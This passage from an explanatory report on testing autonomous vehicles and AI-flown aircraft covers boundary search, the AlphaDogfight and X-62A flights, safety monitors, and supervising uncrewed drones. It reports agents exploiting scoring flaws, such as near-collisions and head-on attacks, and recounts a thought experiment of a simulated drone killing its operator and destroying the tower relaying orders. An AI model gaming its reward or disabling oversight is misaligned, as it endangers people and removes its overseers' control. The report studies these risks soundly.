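| 5 | 5 m south | 1,200 m | North | 1,318 m | Runs out |
| 6 | 5 m north | 1,200 m | South | 1,018 m | Arrives |

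Runs 1 and 2 end differently, so the search tries barrier positions between them and reaches runs 5 and 6. Moving the barrier ten metres between these two runs sends the vessel round the other side and changes whether it arrives. Mullins calls two such neighbouring missions a boundary pair. Runs 1 and 3 lie on either side of another boundary, where the battery becomes just large enough for the northern route.

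The vessel also changes sides between runs 3 and 4, but it arrives both times. A tool that scored only arrival would miss this boundary, while one that also recorded how far north the vessel went would find it. The tester therefore has to choose what to measure, even without deciding which route is wrong.

### Grouping the outcomes

After the simulations, the tool groups the missions by behaviour. Two pass-or-fail scores give four groups: the vehicle completes its mission safely, completes it unsafely, stays safe without completing it, or fails at both. For measurements such as remaining fuel, a clustering algorithm groups similar values without a preset number of groups. The tool then finds each mission's nearest neighbour in another group and reports the closest pairs.

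Mullins and colleagues tested this on artificial problems with known boundaries. When the scores fell into distinct categories, every case the clustering method marked as near a boundary was near one. The method found 88 per cent of the cases near a boundary when there were two parameters, but only 61 per cent when there were three. When the score varied continuously, about half of the cases it marked were not near a boundary. An engineer could therefore trust a reported boundary between distinct kinds of outcome, but could not assume that the method had found every boundary.

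Pass-or-fail scores become unreliable when the vehicle doesn't know exactly where it is. Underwater, it estimates its position from its own motion, and the errors build up. To study the effect, the team simulated 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In one scenario, the vehicle made the same decisions and followed much the same path every time, but one run succeeded completely, another missed a survey area and a third entered a no-go area.

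In another scenario, the vehicle sometimes turned back early because it calculated that it lacked the fuel to overcome the tide. The mission's pass-or-fail result varied less there than elsewhere, but the vehicle's distance from the survey area showed this change of decision clearly.

The team therefore arranged its scores in a tree, with overall success at the top and detailed measurements below, and grouped the missions again at each level. This method found 153 distinct groups in about 853,000 simulated missions scored on 66 measurements. As the navigation error grew, the pass-or-fail boundaries blurred until they separated the groups no better than chance, while boundaries based on distances stayed sharp. The drawback is that an engineer has many more groups to examine.

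### Two million simulated missions

For the largest comparison, Mullins used 18 parameters, including the start time, which determined the tide. The simulated vehicle had to survey three areas in a set order, surface in a transmission area during a set period, avoid obstacles and a no-go area, and return. The team gave it imperfect decision-making software so that all four kinds of outcome would occur reasonably often.

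The team submitted a million missions chosen by the adaptive search and another million spread evenly over the parameters, which is a stricter baseline than purely random sampling. After the team removed invalid missions, such as those with an obstacle on top of the recovery point, 883,000 remained from the adaptive search and 850,000 from the evenly spread set.

On the artificial problems with distinct categories of outcome, the adaptive search needed 500 runs instead of 1,100 to cover 90 per cent of the boundaries with two parameters, and 12,100 instead of 26,200 with three. On the problem with a continuous score, it needed 700 instead of 800. For the vehicle, the search put at least 50 per cent more of its samples on the rarer boundaries, but the boundary pairs were only 4 to 8 per cent closer together. Nobody knew where the vehicle's true boundaries were, so the study could not measure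 how many the search missed.

In one boundary pair, the vehicle failed in both missions to find a way round a barrier and went to the transmission area instead. In one mission, the transmission period was shorter, so the vehicle left the barrier earlier and had enough fuel to finish every task. It then became trapped between the barriers and the no-go area, and as its fuel ran down, it crossed the no-go area to get home. In the other mission, it got home safely without finishing every task. The shorter transmission period led to a more complete mission but also a safety violation, and whether that is better depends on why the area was forbidden.

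### Ten scenarios for the sea

In November 2017, the team took its method to the US Navy's test range at Keyport, Washington. The vehicle was an Iver2, about 1.5 metres long. The team planned 150,000 simulations with 13 parameters, of which 123,000 finished successfully. The vehicle completed its tasks in 93 per cent of them but broke a safety rule in 57 per cent. From these results, Mullins chose five boundary pairs, or ten scenarios:

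| What the pair tests | On one side of the boundary | On the other side |
|---|---|---|
| No-go area near the first waypoint | The vehicle stays out of it | The vehicle enters it |
| No-go area near the second waypoint | The vehicle gives up on the waypoint | The vehicle tries to reach it and enters the no-go area |
| Limited fuel and time | The vehicle completes all its survey areas | The vehicle goes home early |
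| One survey area left after transmitting | The vehicle goes back to finish | The vehicle goes to the recovery point |
| Early end to the transmission period | The vehicle transmits before surveying | The vehicle surveys first |

The second pair is counterintuitive. The vehicle gives up and stays safe when the no-go area is very close to the waypoint, but it tries to reach the waypoint and breaks the rule when the area is slightly further away, even though the task looks easier. A tester who moved the no-go area closer to make the test harder would have seen safer behaviour.

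In the last pair, transmitting first gives a more efficient route, which can decide whether the mission succeeds. An expert who expected the surveys to come first might have marked the better plan as an error. These judgements may be easier for surface vessels, because international rules govern how ships avoid each other. But Johns Hopkins APL, which is developing a tool to measure how well uncrewed vessels follow those rules, describes the rules as vague.

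Before the trials, the team measured the vehicle's drag and battery use in Chesapeake Bay and added local tidal data to the simulator. Mullins considered the chosen scenarios informative and reproducible in the field. But the vehicle had no sonar for detecting obstacles, and the team could not put large obstacles in the water, so it used no-go areas that a simulated sonar could detect. The trials could therefore test navigation and decisions in real currents, but could not reveal a boundary that depended on what a real sonar detects.

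The Department of Defense recommends this kind of search in its guidebook for choosing live tests, and refers readers to the Johns Hopkins tool. The guidebook pairs boundary testing with outlier search, which looks for results far from the average. Safety violations were the majority result in the Keyport simulations, so an outlier search on the safety results would not have picked them out, while a boundary search shows where they begin. An outlier search is more useful for finding a single mission that uses far more fuel than the rest. The department warns that both methods need sufficiently representative simulations.

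### Designed experiments on a rescue vessel

A tester who cannot run a million simulations can plan a much smaller set. *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors* (Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, 2025) does this for an autonomous surface vessel made by the Norwegian company Kongsberg. In the simulation, the vessel had to find another vessel in distress, which might not be at the position given in its distress call. Unlike the boundary search, this method starts by defining failure, here as not detecting the other vessel.

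The researchers used orthogonal arrays, sets of tests in which every pair of values appears equally often. The four cases in the Remote Agent's camera example are a small orthogonal array. They began with 12 parameters at two values each. Testing every combination would have taken 4,096 runs. They did 16 instead, fitted a regression to estimate the effect of each parameter, and found that six had an effect.

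Next, the researchers chose five values for each of six conditions, such as wind speed and visibility, and ran 25 tests for each of two camera resolutions. The vessel missed its target once with the low-resolution camera and seven times with the high-resolution one. Experts from the company then picked combinations whose outcome they could not predict, and the researchers ran sets of eight tests around them.

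The study took 259 tests, whereas testing every combination would have taken 52,315. Starting from the most favourable conditions and changing one parameter at a time would have found none of the rescue vessel's failures, which came from several moderately difficult conditions occurring together. For the Remote Agent, changing one value at a time did find most of the known bugs.

Testing fewer combinations can miss failures. When the researchers tested all 64 combinations in one small area, they found 40 failures, compared with six from the eight-run array. The full results also showed interactions among three or more parameters, which the simple regression could not represent. Haugen and colleagues recommend the method for systems that are not critical to safety.

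They define harmful emergent behaviour as a combination of conditions in which the vessel fails "non-intuitively", so the label depends on what the experts expected. Some results stopped surprising the experts once they had thought about them. For example, the vessel detected its target more often when the target's heading changed, because it then had a better angle of view. Porter and colleagues would object to calling something emergent merely because it is surprising, and here the change in detection stopped counting as emergent once somebody explained it.

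### Boundaries that may exist only in the simulator

The strangest result came from the low-resolution camera. The vessel missed its target in only one of a set of eight tests, the one that combined the weaker wind, lower waves, shorter distance and clearer visibility. The researchers then ran tests under conditions closer and closer to these. The vessel always succeeded when they shifted each condition by 0.16 per cent of its range, or about six metres for the target's position, but always failed when they shifted each by 0.08 per cent.

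Haugen and colleagues put the probability of failure in the surrounding area, which extended 10 per cent of the range each way, at between 0.8 and 1.6 per cent. But those figures compare widths along a single parameter. If the pocket is about equally narrow in all six parameters, it fills at most 0.016<sup>6</sup> of the area, or about two parts in 100 billion.

If there were only one pocket of that size, it is extremely unlikely that any of the 259 tests would have landed in it. There may be a great many such pockets, or the simulator may produce them, for instance through how it times the camera's sweep. The researchers repeated their runs, but repetition in the same simulator cannot show which explanation is right. A second simulator or a test at sea might, although nobody could set wind and waves at sea to within a fraction of a per cent.

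A simulator can also make a boundary look sharper than it is. The Johns Hopkins simulations showed clear boundaries between success and failure when they had no navigation error, but with enough error, the tool classified the entire range of conditions as a boundary. A tester who used only the error-free version might choose two scenarios on opposite sides of a boundary and find at sea that the vessel could succeed or fail in either one.

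Simplifying the system under test carries a similar risk. Some vehicle software runs only in real time, so simulating a mission of several hours takes several hours. Mullins trained a neural network to imitate such software and run faster. The boundaries where the network's behaviour changed closely matched those of the original software, but the network's accuracy depended on the distance from a boundary. A tester should therefore use the real software to rerun any boundary pair found with the network.

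## Artificial intelligence pilots in the X-62A test aircraft

An inaccurate simulator can mislead testers about what a vehicle will do at sea. If the system also learned its behaviour in the simulator, the inaccuracies can shape that behaviour too. The US military faces this problem with AI agents, programs that learn to fly fighter aircraft mostly by trial and error in simulated fights. The agents started on a virtual F-16, and since December 2022 they have flown the X-62A, a real F-16 modified for testing.

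### The simulated dogfights of August 2020

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to see whether an AI agent could earn the respect of fighter pilots. A dogfight is a fight between aircraft close enough for their pilots to see each other. Eight companies entered agents they had developed in less than a year. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the agent from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat the other seven and then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot.

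The pilot, call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently completed the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Banger lasted longer in each round but never hit the agent's aircraft.

Heron's agent usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart in training. The rule prevents accidents, but getting too close is also dangerous in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* recounts that Banger started by following the training rules and then tried to learn from the agent's more aggressive flying.

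The agent also had better information than any real pilot, because the simulator gave it the exact position and movement of both aircraft. One of the event's hosts, a weapons school graduate, pointed this out to Aviation Today (2020). The host also called the agent's aim "superhuman".

The scoring helps to explain the head-on attacks. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the simulator and their own agent, which Lockheed Martin entered. It came second and also beat a human weapons instructor 5–0. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

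(3000 − *d*)/2500

In the simulator, damage to an opponent rose from 0 at a range of 3,000 feet to 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet. An agent therefore had good reason to get close and faced no penalty for nearly hitting its opponent. Heron's tactic was correct by the simulator's standard, but an instructor would have stopped the exercise.

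Pope and colleagues could choose tactics for their own agent by changing its rewards. Hits were too rare early in training for it to learn from them alone, so the team added rewards for getting into a good position. They trained three separate flying programs, and a fourth program chose among them ten times a second. One of the three learned to reach the "control zone" behind an opponent's tail, where the opponent can do nothing to remove the attacker's advantage. The other two, called shooters, earned their position reward simply for pointing the aircraft's nose at the opponent. The team's formulas give the following rewards when the nose is 10 degrees off target:

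| Position of the agent's aircraft | Control-zone program | Shooter programs |
|---|---|---|
| Directly behind the opponent | +0.94 | −0.28 |
| Directly in front of the opponent | −1.00 | −0.28 |

This part of the reward did not penalize the shooters for being in front of the opponent, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The control-zone program learned tactics closer to those pilots teach. Neither reward is the true measure of a good dogfight, and an engineer who wanted different tactics could have written another reward.

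The team also found that the same agent could fly the same fight differently on different types of graphics processor, because identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about 0.000001. The agent acted 50 times a second, so these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by truncating each control command to two decimal places. Commands of 0.437123 and 0.437124 then both become 0.43, although 0.439999 and 0.440001 become 0.43 and 0.44.

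### From training rules to limits

The contest was preparation for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which put agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA (2023) lists agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which had its own programme on the same aircraft, counts 12 flights across the two programmes between 1 and 16 December 2022. The opponents on those flights were simulated.

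Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that, according to programme manager Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, earlier simulations had nothing to stop the agents from exceeding the F-16's structural limits. He said the team added rules to prevent this shortly before live flight. The article adds that an agent could fly the X-62A only after showing that it could routinely fly safely. The simulations Hefron described may not have included the 2020 contest final, because Air & Space Forces Magazine says that Heron's agent pulled no more g than a real F-16 could.

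In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, one of the company's engineers describes the "knock-it-off" criteria, the conditions for breaking off a fight. The aircraft had to stay above 10,000 feet, compared with 1,000 feet in the contest. It also had to stay at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, twice the distance in the training rule for human pilots. This separation ruled out the closest part of the contest's gun range, where the damage was greatest.

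Shield AI set targets for tactics too. Before flying, an agent had to shoot down its opponent in more than 90 per cent of the fights it began in an attacking position, and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those it began on the defensive. An agent could meet both targets against weak opponents and still lose to a good pilot.

The live fights became more demanding in stages. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) writes that the X-62A first flew defensive manoeuvres against human-piloted F-16s, then attacking ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in just over a second.

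Over 21 flights, the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, sometimes within a day. The Remote Agent's review board had turned down most late changes. The X-62A team could accept many more because it left a separate safety system unchanged. A mistake in a new agent could therefore spoil a test without adding much risk to the aircraft.

The first dogfights against a human-flown F-16 took place in September 2023. The agents kept to all the training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, and Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch them off. Hefron told Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely in air combat. He would not say who won because the results were classified, so the public record does not show whether the agents fought well.

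### The agent that closed too fast

After the first flights, Hefron said the team had found no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

Pilots noticed that the agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that the aircraft should slow its approach as it gets nearer to its target. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and Shield AI says that the agent's precision and safety improved immediately on later flights.

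The company does not publish the rule, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose the closing speed, in feet per second, may be at most a tenth of the distance in feet. At 3,000 feet the agent may close at 300 feet per second. If it held that speed, it would reach the 1,000-foot limit in less than seven seconds. If it slows as the rule requires, it takes eleven seconds and arrives at 100 feet per second, which gives it more time to aim and much more room to break away.

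The rewards for Lockheed's contest agent already included a similar idea. The agent earned a bonus for closing on an opponent from behind, but when the opponent was 1,000 feet away, the bonus was only about 2 per cent of its long-range value. The team had consulted fighter pilots about that part of the reward.

Pilots' judgement served as the oracle, and engineers then wrote it into the training, as the developers of ACAS X had written it into their costs. The closure rule seems to have made the agent both safer and more accurate, so there was little reason to dispute it. The 500-foot rule is harder to assess. It protects pilots during training, and partly protects them from debris in combat, but a commander might accept both risks for an uncrewed aircraft that is cheap to replace. Heron's tactic could therefore be right for a drone but wrong for a crewed fighter with the same gun and the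 same opponent.

### What safety trips can judge

The X-62A has a system of "safety trips", a form of runtime assurance, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the agent, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot.

The Air Force first proved the safety system in the late 1990s and did not change it when it installed the AI agents. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that it can be "disconcerting" when the system trips, because the situation keeps looking bad for a moment before it improves. But Gray also said that the system protects the aircraft so well that every AI test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

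A trip ends the test. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a gentler system called Guardrails, which takes over gradually. It combines what the pilot or agent asks for with a safe backup manoeuvre, here a level turn through 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is *e*<sup>−β*h*</sup>, where *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would keep from any limit if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how early the system steps in. Far from any limit, λ is almost 0 and the request passes through unchanged. When no margin is left, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

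In an invented example, β is set so that λ is one half when the margin is 500 feet. A pilot heading for the altitude floor commands 0.5 g to push the nose down, and the backup manoeuvre commands 1.5 g. With 1,000 feet of margin, λ is a quarter and the blended command is 0.75 g. At 500 feet it is 1 g, and when no margin is left it is the full 1.5 g, whatever the pilot does with the stick.

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling, the boundary of the permitted airspace, and g-force limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the altitude and airspace limits, but the g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response to commands is more complicated than the one modelled in Guardrails.

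The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot kept pushing against them. The researchers could have reduced this by taking more control away from the pilot, but chose not to. Intervening too early also has drawbacks. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* reports that some F-16 pilots switched off an automatic ground-avoidance system because it kept pulling up for obstacles that weren't there.

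No AI agent was flying in these tests. Guardrails treats a dangerous command the same way whoever sends it, so the results should apply to AI agents to some extent. But an agent trained without Guardrails might respond badly when the aircraft stops following its commands.

Both kinds of monitor compare measurements with preset limits, so they can check altitude, g or distance very well but cannot assess tactics. An agent that flew straight and level at 15,000 feet in front of an enemy's gun would not break any limit. A promising manoeuvre that dipped below the altitude floor would trip the monitor, and the testers would never find out whether it would have worked.

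Safety pilots can notice dangers that no written limit covers, and they can give their opinion of a tactic. But their job in the cockpit is to decide whether to take over, and a safe manoeuvre can still be foolish or strange.

### Have Remy and the turn that nobody recognised

In 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, on agents that dodge missiles fired from the ground. They called the project Have Remy, after the rat who controls a cook's movements in the film *Ratatouille*. Aerospace America interviewed several participants.

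Skunk Works developed dozens of agents and trained them with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's conditions so that what an agent learns also works in the real world. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope was that the real aircraft would fall within the range of conditions the agents had already met.

Suppose, in another invented example, that engineers do not know whether the real aircraft will roll quickly or slowly. Agent A dodges 95 per cent of missiles in a quick-rolling simulator but only 40 per cent in a slow-rolling one. Agent B dodges 85 and 80 per cent. Engineers who trained only in the quick simulator would choose A. If they used both roll rates equally, they would choose B, which averages 82.5 per cent to A's 67.5. B performs slightly worse if the aircraft rolls quickly, as the engineers think most likely, but much better if it rolls slowly.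 This method protects them only against errors in the properties they thought to vary, and within the range they chose.

Domain randomisation was central to the method by the time of Have Remy. Pope and colleagues had listed it as future work after the 2020 contest, where every fight used the same model of the F-16 and perfect sensor data.

The best agents moved up from low-fidelity to medium- and then high-fidelity simulators. A low-fidelity simulator leaves out much of how an aircraft behaves, but it is fast enough to run billions of missions, by Lockheed's count. In the last simulator, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the agents fly the manoeuvres planned for the real aircraft. This sequence saves time, but it eliminates any agent that does badly in the low-fidelity simulator, even if it would have done well in the real aircraft.

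At least five agents flew the X-62A, in about half a dozen flights in the autumn of 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports a total of more than 100 test points, the individual trials that make up a flight. The crew took off by hand, picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The agent then flew the real aircraft against a simulated missile until it dodged the missile, was hit, or went beyond the safety limits. The crew then took back control.

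The agents usually did what the crews expected, such as weaving, or rolling upside down and pulling. But Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that they sometimes did things a fighter pilot would not recognise as a traditional way to evade a missile. Wang recalled that one agent, while turning left, "banked right and then pushed", which lifted the crew out of their seats. The turn ended in a dive, and Wang described the flight as "extremely nauseating".

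The manoeuvre makes physical sense. In an ordinary left turn, the pilot banks left, which tilts the top of the aircraft left, and pulls back on the stick to increase lift in that direction. If the aircraft banks right instead, its belly tilts left. Pushing the stick far enough forward then makes the wings pull towards the belly, so the aircraft still turns left but also descends.

In an ordinary left turn at 2 g, an aircraft banked 60 degrees accelerates sideways at about 1.7 g and stays level. If it instead banks 60 degrees right and pushes to −1 g, it still accelerates left, but at half that rate, and it also accelerates downwards at 1.5 g, which is faster than free fall. These numbers are illustrative because the real ones are not public.

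The agent may have found a good way to turn and lose height at the same time, without first rolling to the left. It may have ignored the crew's discomfort, if nothing in its training accounted for it. Or it may have learned to exploit a weakness in the simulated missile that a real missile does not have. Watching the flight cannot show which explanation is right. A tester could fire the same simulated missile many times against the agent's turn and against an ordinary left turn from the same starting point, then compare how many hit. Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in a similar way. The people who described the turn to Aerospace America did not say whether it evaded the missile.

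The team mainly wanted to know whether the agents would fly the real aircraft as they had flown the simulated one. Wang, Wu and a Lockheed manager all said that they did. All three stressed that the project was not about whether the agents dodged every missile, and in some scenarios dodging was impossible. Lockheed also used monitoring software to compare an agent's behaviour in the air with its behaviour in simulation, but its announcement gives no figure for how closely the two matched.

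It is reasonable to measure transfer first because testers do not need a list of correct manoeuvres. The agent's simulated flight supplies the expected result, so a strange turn passes if the agent also makes it in simulation. If the simulated and real flights match well, testers can learn about the agent's tactics from thousands of cheap simulated missiles, but if they match poorly, testers can learn little about the real aircraft from those simulations.

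A bad tactic could also pass this test easily, because an agent that always turned towards the missile could transfer perfectly. The missile was simulated even when the aircraft was real, so the flights could check the model of the aircraft but not the model of the missile. The Aviationist points out that real crews also use flares, chaff and jamming against missiles. None of the project's descriptions mentions these.

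In Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), OJ Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, says that the aircraft responded "in a tactically appropriate way to keep the pilot alive". That may well be true of this flight, but outsiders cannot check it without hit rates or a comparison with what pilots would have done. Sanchez also said that the software could either fly an uncrewed aircraft or assist a pilot. These two uses need different standards. An uncrewed aircraft has no one on board to be affected by negative g, but its supervisor would have to judge the surprising turn without feeling it.

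### The drone that attacked its operator

In June 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the Air Force, made headlines with a story about a simulated drone. In his story, the drone's task was to destroy missile sites, but its operator sometimes told it not to. The drone killed the operator, and when its trainers took points away for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

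The Air Force said it had run no such simulation, and Hamilton later called the story "a thought experiment". The story is therefore not evidence that any drone has behaved this way, or of how likely one is to. Training could have produced this result only if somebody had put the operator and the tower into the simulator as things the drone could destroy, and had awarded points for targets hit against orders.

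The story does illustrate the real difficulty that penalising one unwanted action leaves all the others available. The 2020 dogfights are better evidence because they happened. The scoring deducted points for being shot and for flying too low but not for nearly colliding, and the winning agent nearly collided.

In a real flight test a month after the headlines, engineers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton commanded a group, gave a small uncrewed aircraft a route that crossed the boundary of its permitted airspace. Each time the aircraft came close to the boundary, a watchdog program between the autonomy software and the aircraft cut off the software and sent the aircraft back to a set point. The watchdog made this correction by overriding the autonomy software, although Sandboxx describes it as the AI making the right decision.

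### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a military test pilot, lists what the X-62A flights had not yet covered: real sensors, uncooperative opponents, defended airspace and any mission other than air combat. Flights in which an agent receives its opponent's exact position from a data link do not show whether it can find the opponent itself.

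In April 2026, the Test Pilot School began to fill the first gap. An agent steered the X-62A towards another aircraft using live data from an onboard infrared sensor. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target as a T-38 jet, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* counts 27 intercepts in eight flights. An intercept is easier to judge than a dogfight because a tester can measure whether the aircraft reached the right position. In a parallel project, the school tested stronger safety rules meant to keep agents within user-set limits (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

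Besides the X-62A, agents can fly several ordinary F-16s that a programme called VENOM has converted. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) dates the first check flights to June 2026 and the first flights under an agent's control to July, after ground tests and simulations going back to 2024. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent. In *美軍 AI 代理自主駕駛 F-16 成功 現役戰機智慧化邁新里程* (2026), the Taiwanese reporter 葉 adds that the pilot can switch between human and AI control, and that the conversion leaves the F-16's core software unchanged.

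DARPA plans to use these aircraft to develop agents that fight in groups and beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI-flown dogfights within visual range as routine by September 2026. Longer-range fights will be harder to judge because much more depends on what each side's sensors have detected, and a good decision may not help until minutes later, if at all.

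Researchers in Brazil trained agents in simulated fights between two pairs of aircraft, as described in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026). In early trials, the researchers rewarded each agent for its own position, and the two agents pursued conflicting goals and left their formation exposed. When both agents instead received a single reward based on the whole team's position, they began to support each other and coordinate their manoeuvres, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

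Designers hope for this kind of emergent behaviour. Brazilian fighter pilots watched recordings of the fights and recognised tactics from their own training. Dantas and colleagues are careful not to overstate this result, because the aircraft stayed at one altitude, the opponents never adapted and the pilots' review was informal. The pilots' approval is good evidence that the agents had learned something pilots already know. Pilot approval would be a much less useful test of the left turn in Have Remy, because a panel might have marked it down as unfamiliar even if it worked.

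## Supervising the YFQ-42A drone when its actions surprise the operator

The X-62A carried a safety pilot who could take the controls from its AI agents. The US Air Force is now testing combat aircraft with nobody on board, such as the YFQ-42A, so a supervisor elsewhere has to decide whether an odd manoeuvre is a mistake. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Greg Search argues that no existing guidance teaches operators how to make that decision. Search, a major and test pilot, was the first Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A.

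The YFQ-42A belongs to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A, and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A for the same programme. Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* names Collins Aerospace and Shield AI as the suppliers of the two aircraft's mission software. Both companies build to a common government design that separates the software from the aircraft, so in theory the Air Force could move an agent from one type of aircraft to another.

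### The inappropriate turn

Search describes the first live flight of the programme's shared autonomy core. The agent had to hold an altitude and airspeed within an area marked on a map, so it had to work out which way to turn to stay inside. An ordinary autopilot could do this with fixed rules, and a human pilot with common sense. The aircraft made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. Search then commanded a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance that the aircraft would turn in an unexpected direction and cause a mid-air collision.

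Search does not say what was wrong with the turn. The turn may have pointed the aircraft out of its area, which would have been an error under the task's terms. Or the aircraft may have turned left where the team expected right and still had room to stay inside. The override was sensible either way, but it also ended the experiment, because nobody could then see where the agent's route would have led.

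The date is also uncertain. Search says the test flying took place "last fall", meaning autumn 2025, but does not say which aircraft made the turn. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) dates the YFQ-42A's first semi-autonomous mission to February 2026, so Search may be describing another aircraft or an earlier trial that the company does not count.

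In the February test, a person on the ground sent commands for more than four hours, and the aircraft's software carried them out "with high accuracy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. A tester can easily judge this kind of accuracy by comparing the heading the operator ordered with the heading the aircraft flew, but when the agent chooses the heading itself, there is no ordered heading to compare.

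### Why a surprise used to mean a malfunction

Aircrews usually respond to unexpected behaviour by assuming that something has broken. This is a good habit with rule-based software, which should do only what engineers have programmed it to do. Even when a conventional uncrewed aircraft loses contact with its pilot, it follows a fixed set of approved actions that the pilot already knows. A correct action may still surprise a pilot who has forgotten a rule, but the pilot can look the rule up afterwards.

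An agent has no list of actions to look up. The Air Force wants agents because they may find workable solutions that their operators did not anticipate, and an operator who overrides every surprising action loses those solutions. Search fears that the Air Force would then have spent billions of dollars on "just another drone".

Search gives the example of a routine combat patrol in which one corner of the patrol area becomes unavailable. A human pilot makes a small adjustment and carries on along the boundary. The change opens many new routes for an agent, which may cut the corner to cover more ground.

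Suppose the area is a square with 10-kilometre sides, and the closed part is a 3-kilometre square in its north-east corner. A pilot who follows the new boundary flies north for 7 kilometres along the eastern edge, then goes round the two inner sides of the closed square. The lap is still 40 kilometres. An agent could instead fly straight from the south-east corner of the area to the inner corner of the closed square and then to the north-west corner, which would shorten the lap to about 35 kilometres.

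A supervisor would see the aircraft leave the eastern edge 7 kilometres early and head directly for the closed airspace, which looks like a serious error. Whether it is one depends partly on sensor range, because the shorter route takes the aircraft up to 2.8 kilometres from the boundary. With a range of 3 kilometres, the aircraft can still observe the whole boundary and gets round it sooner, but a range of 1 kilometre leaves part of the boundary unwatched. A cautious supervisor might also want more room between the route and the closed airspace.

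### How often a surprising action is an error

Search wants operators to judge surprises with probability instead of instinct but does not work through a calculation. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1 per cent of an agent's decisions are errors, that 90 per cent of errors look surprising to the operator, and that 5 per cent of correct decisions do too. In 10,000 decisions:

- 100 are errors, and 90 of these look surprising;
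- 9,900 are correct, and 495 of these look surprising.

The operator is surprised 585 times, and the agent is wrong in 90 of those cases, or about 15 per cent. In general, if *e* is the error rate, *a* is the share of errors that look surprising and *b* is the share of correct decisions that do, the probability that a surprising action is an error is

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

If the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, about 2 per cent of surprising decisions are errors. Surprise is still evidence of error, since an error is 18 times as likely as a correct decision to look surprising. But correct decisions are so much more common that they account for most of the surprises.

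The result also depends on how well the operator knows the agent. An operator who has watched it fly for months might find only 1 per cent of its correct decisions surprising:

| Error rate | Chance of error if 5% of correct decisions look surprising | Chance of error if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |

Surprise is a better warning of error when the operator has experience with the agent and knows which conditions make it more likely to make mistakes. If closing a corner of the patrol area raises the agent's error rate from 1 to 10 per cent, a surprising turn that would probably have been correct the day before is now probably wrong.

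An operator who watches only for surprises will also miss the 10% of errors that look normal. In the first example, that is 10 errors among 9,415 unsurprising decisions. Runtime assurance can catch some of these errors, but only those that bring the aircraft near a preset limit.

### The cost of a wrong guess

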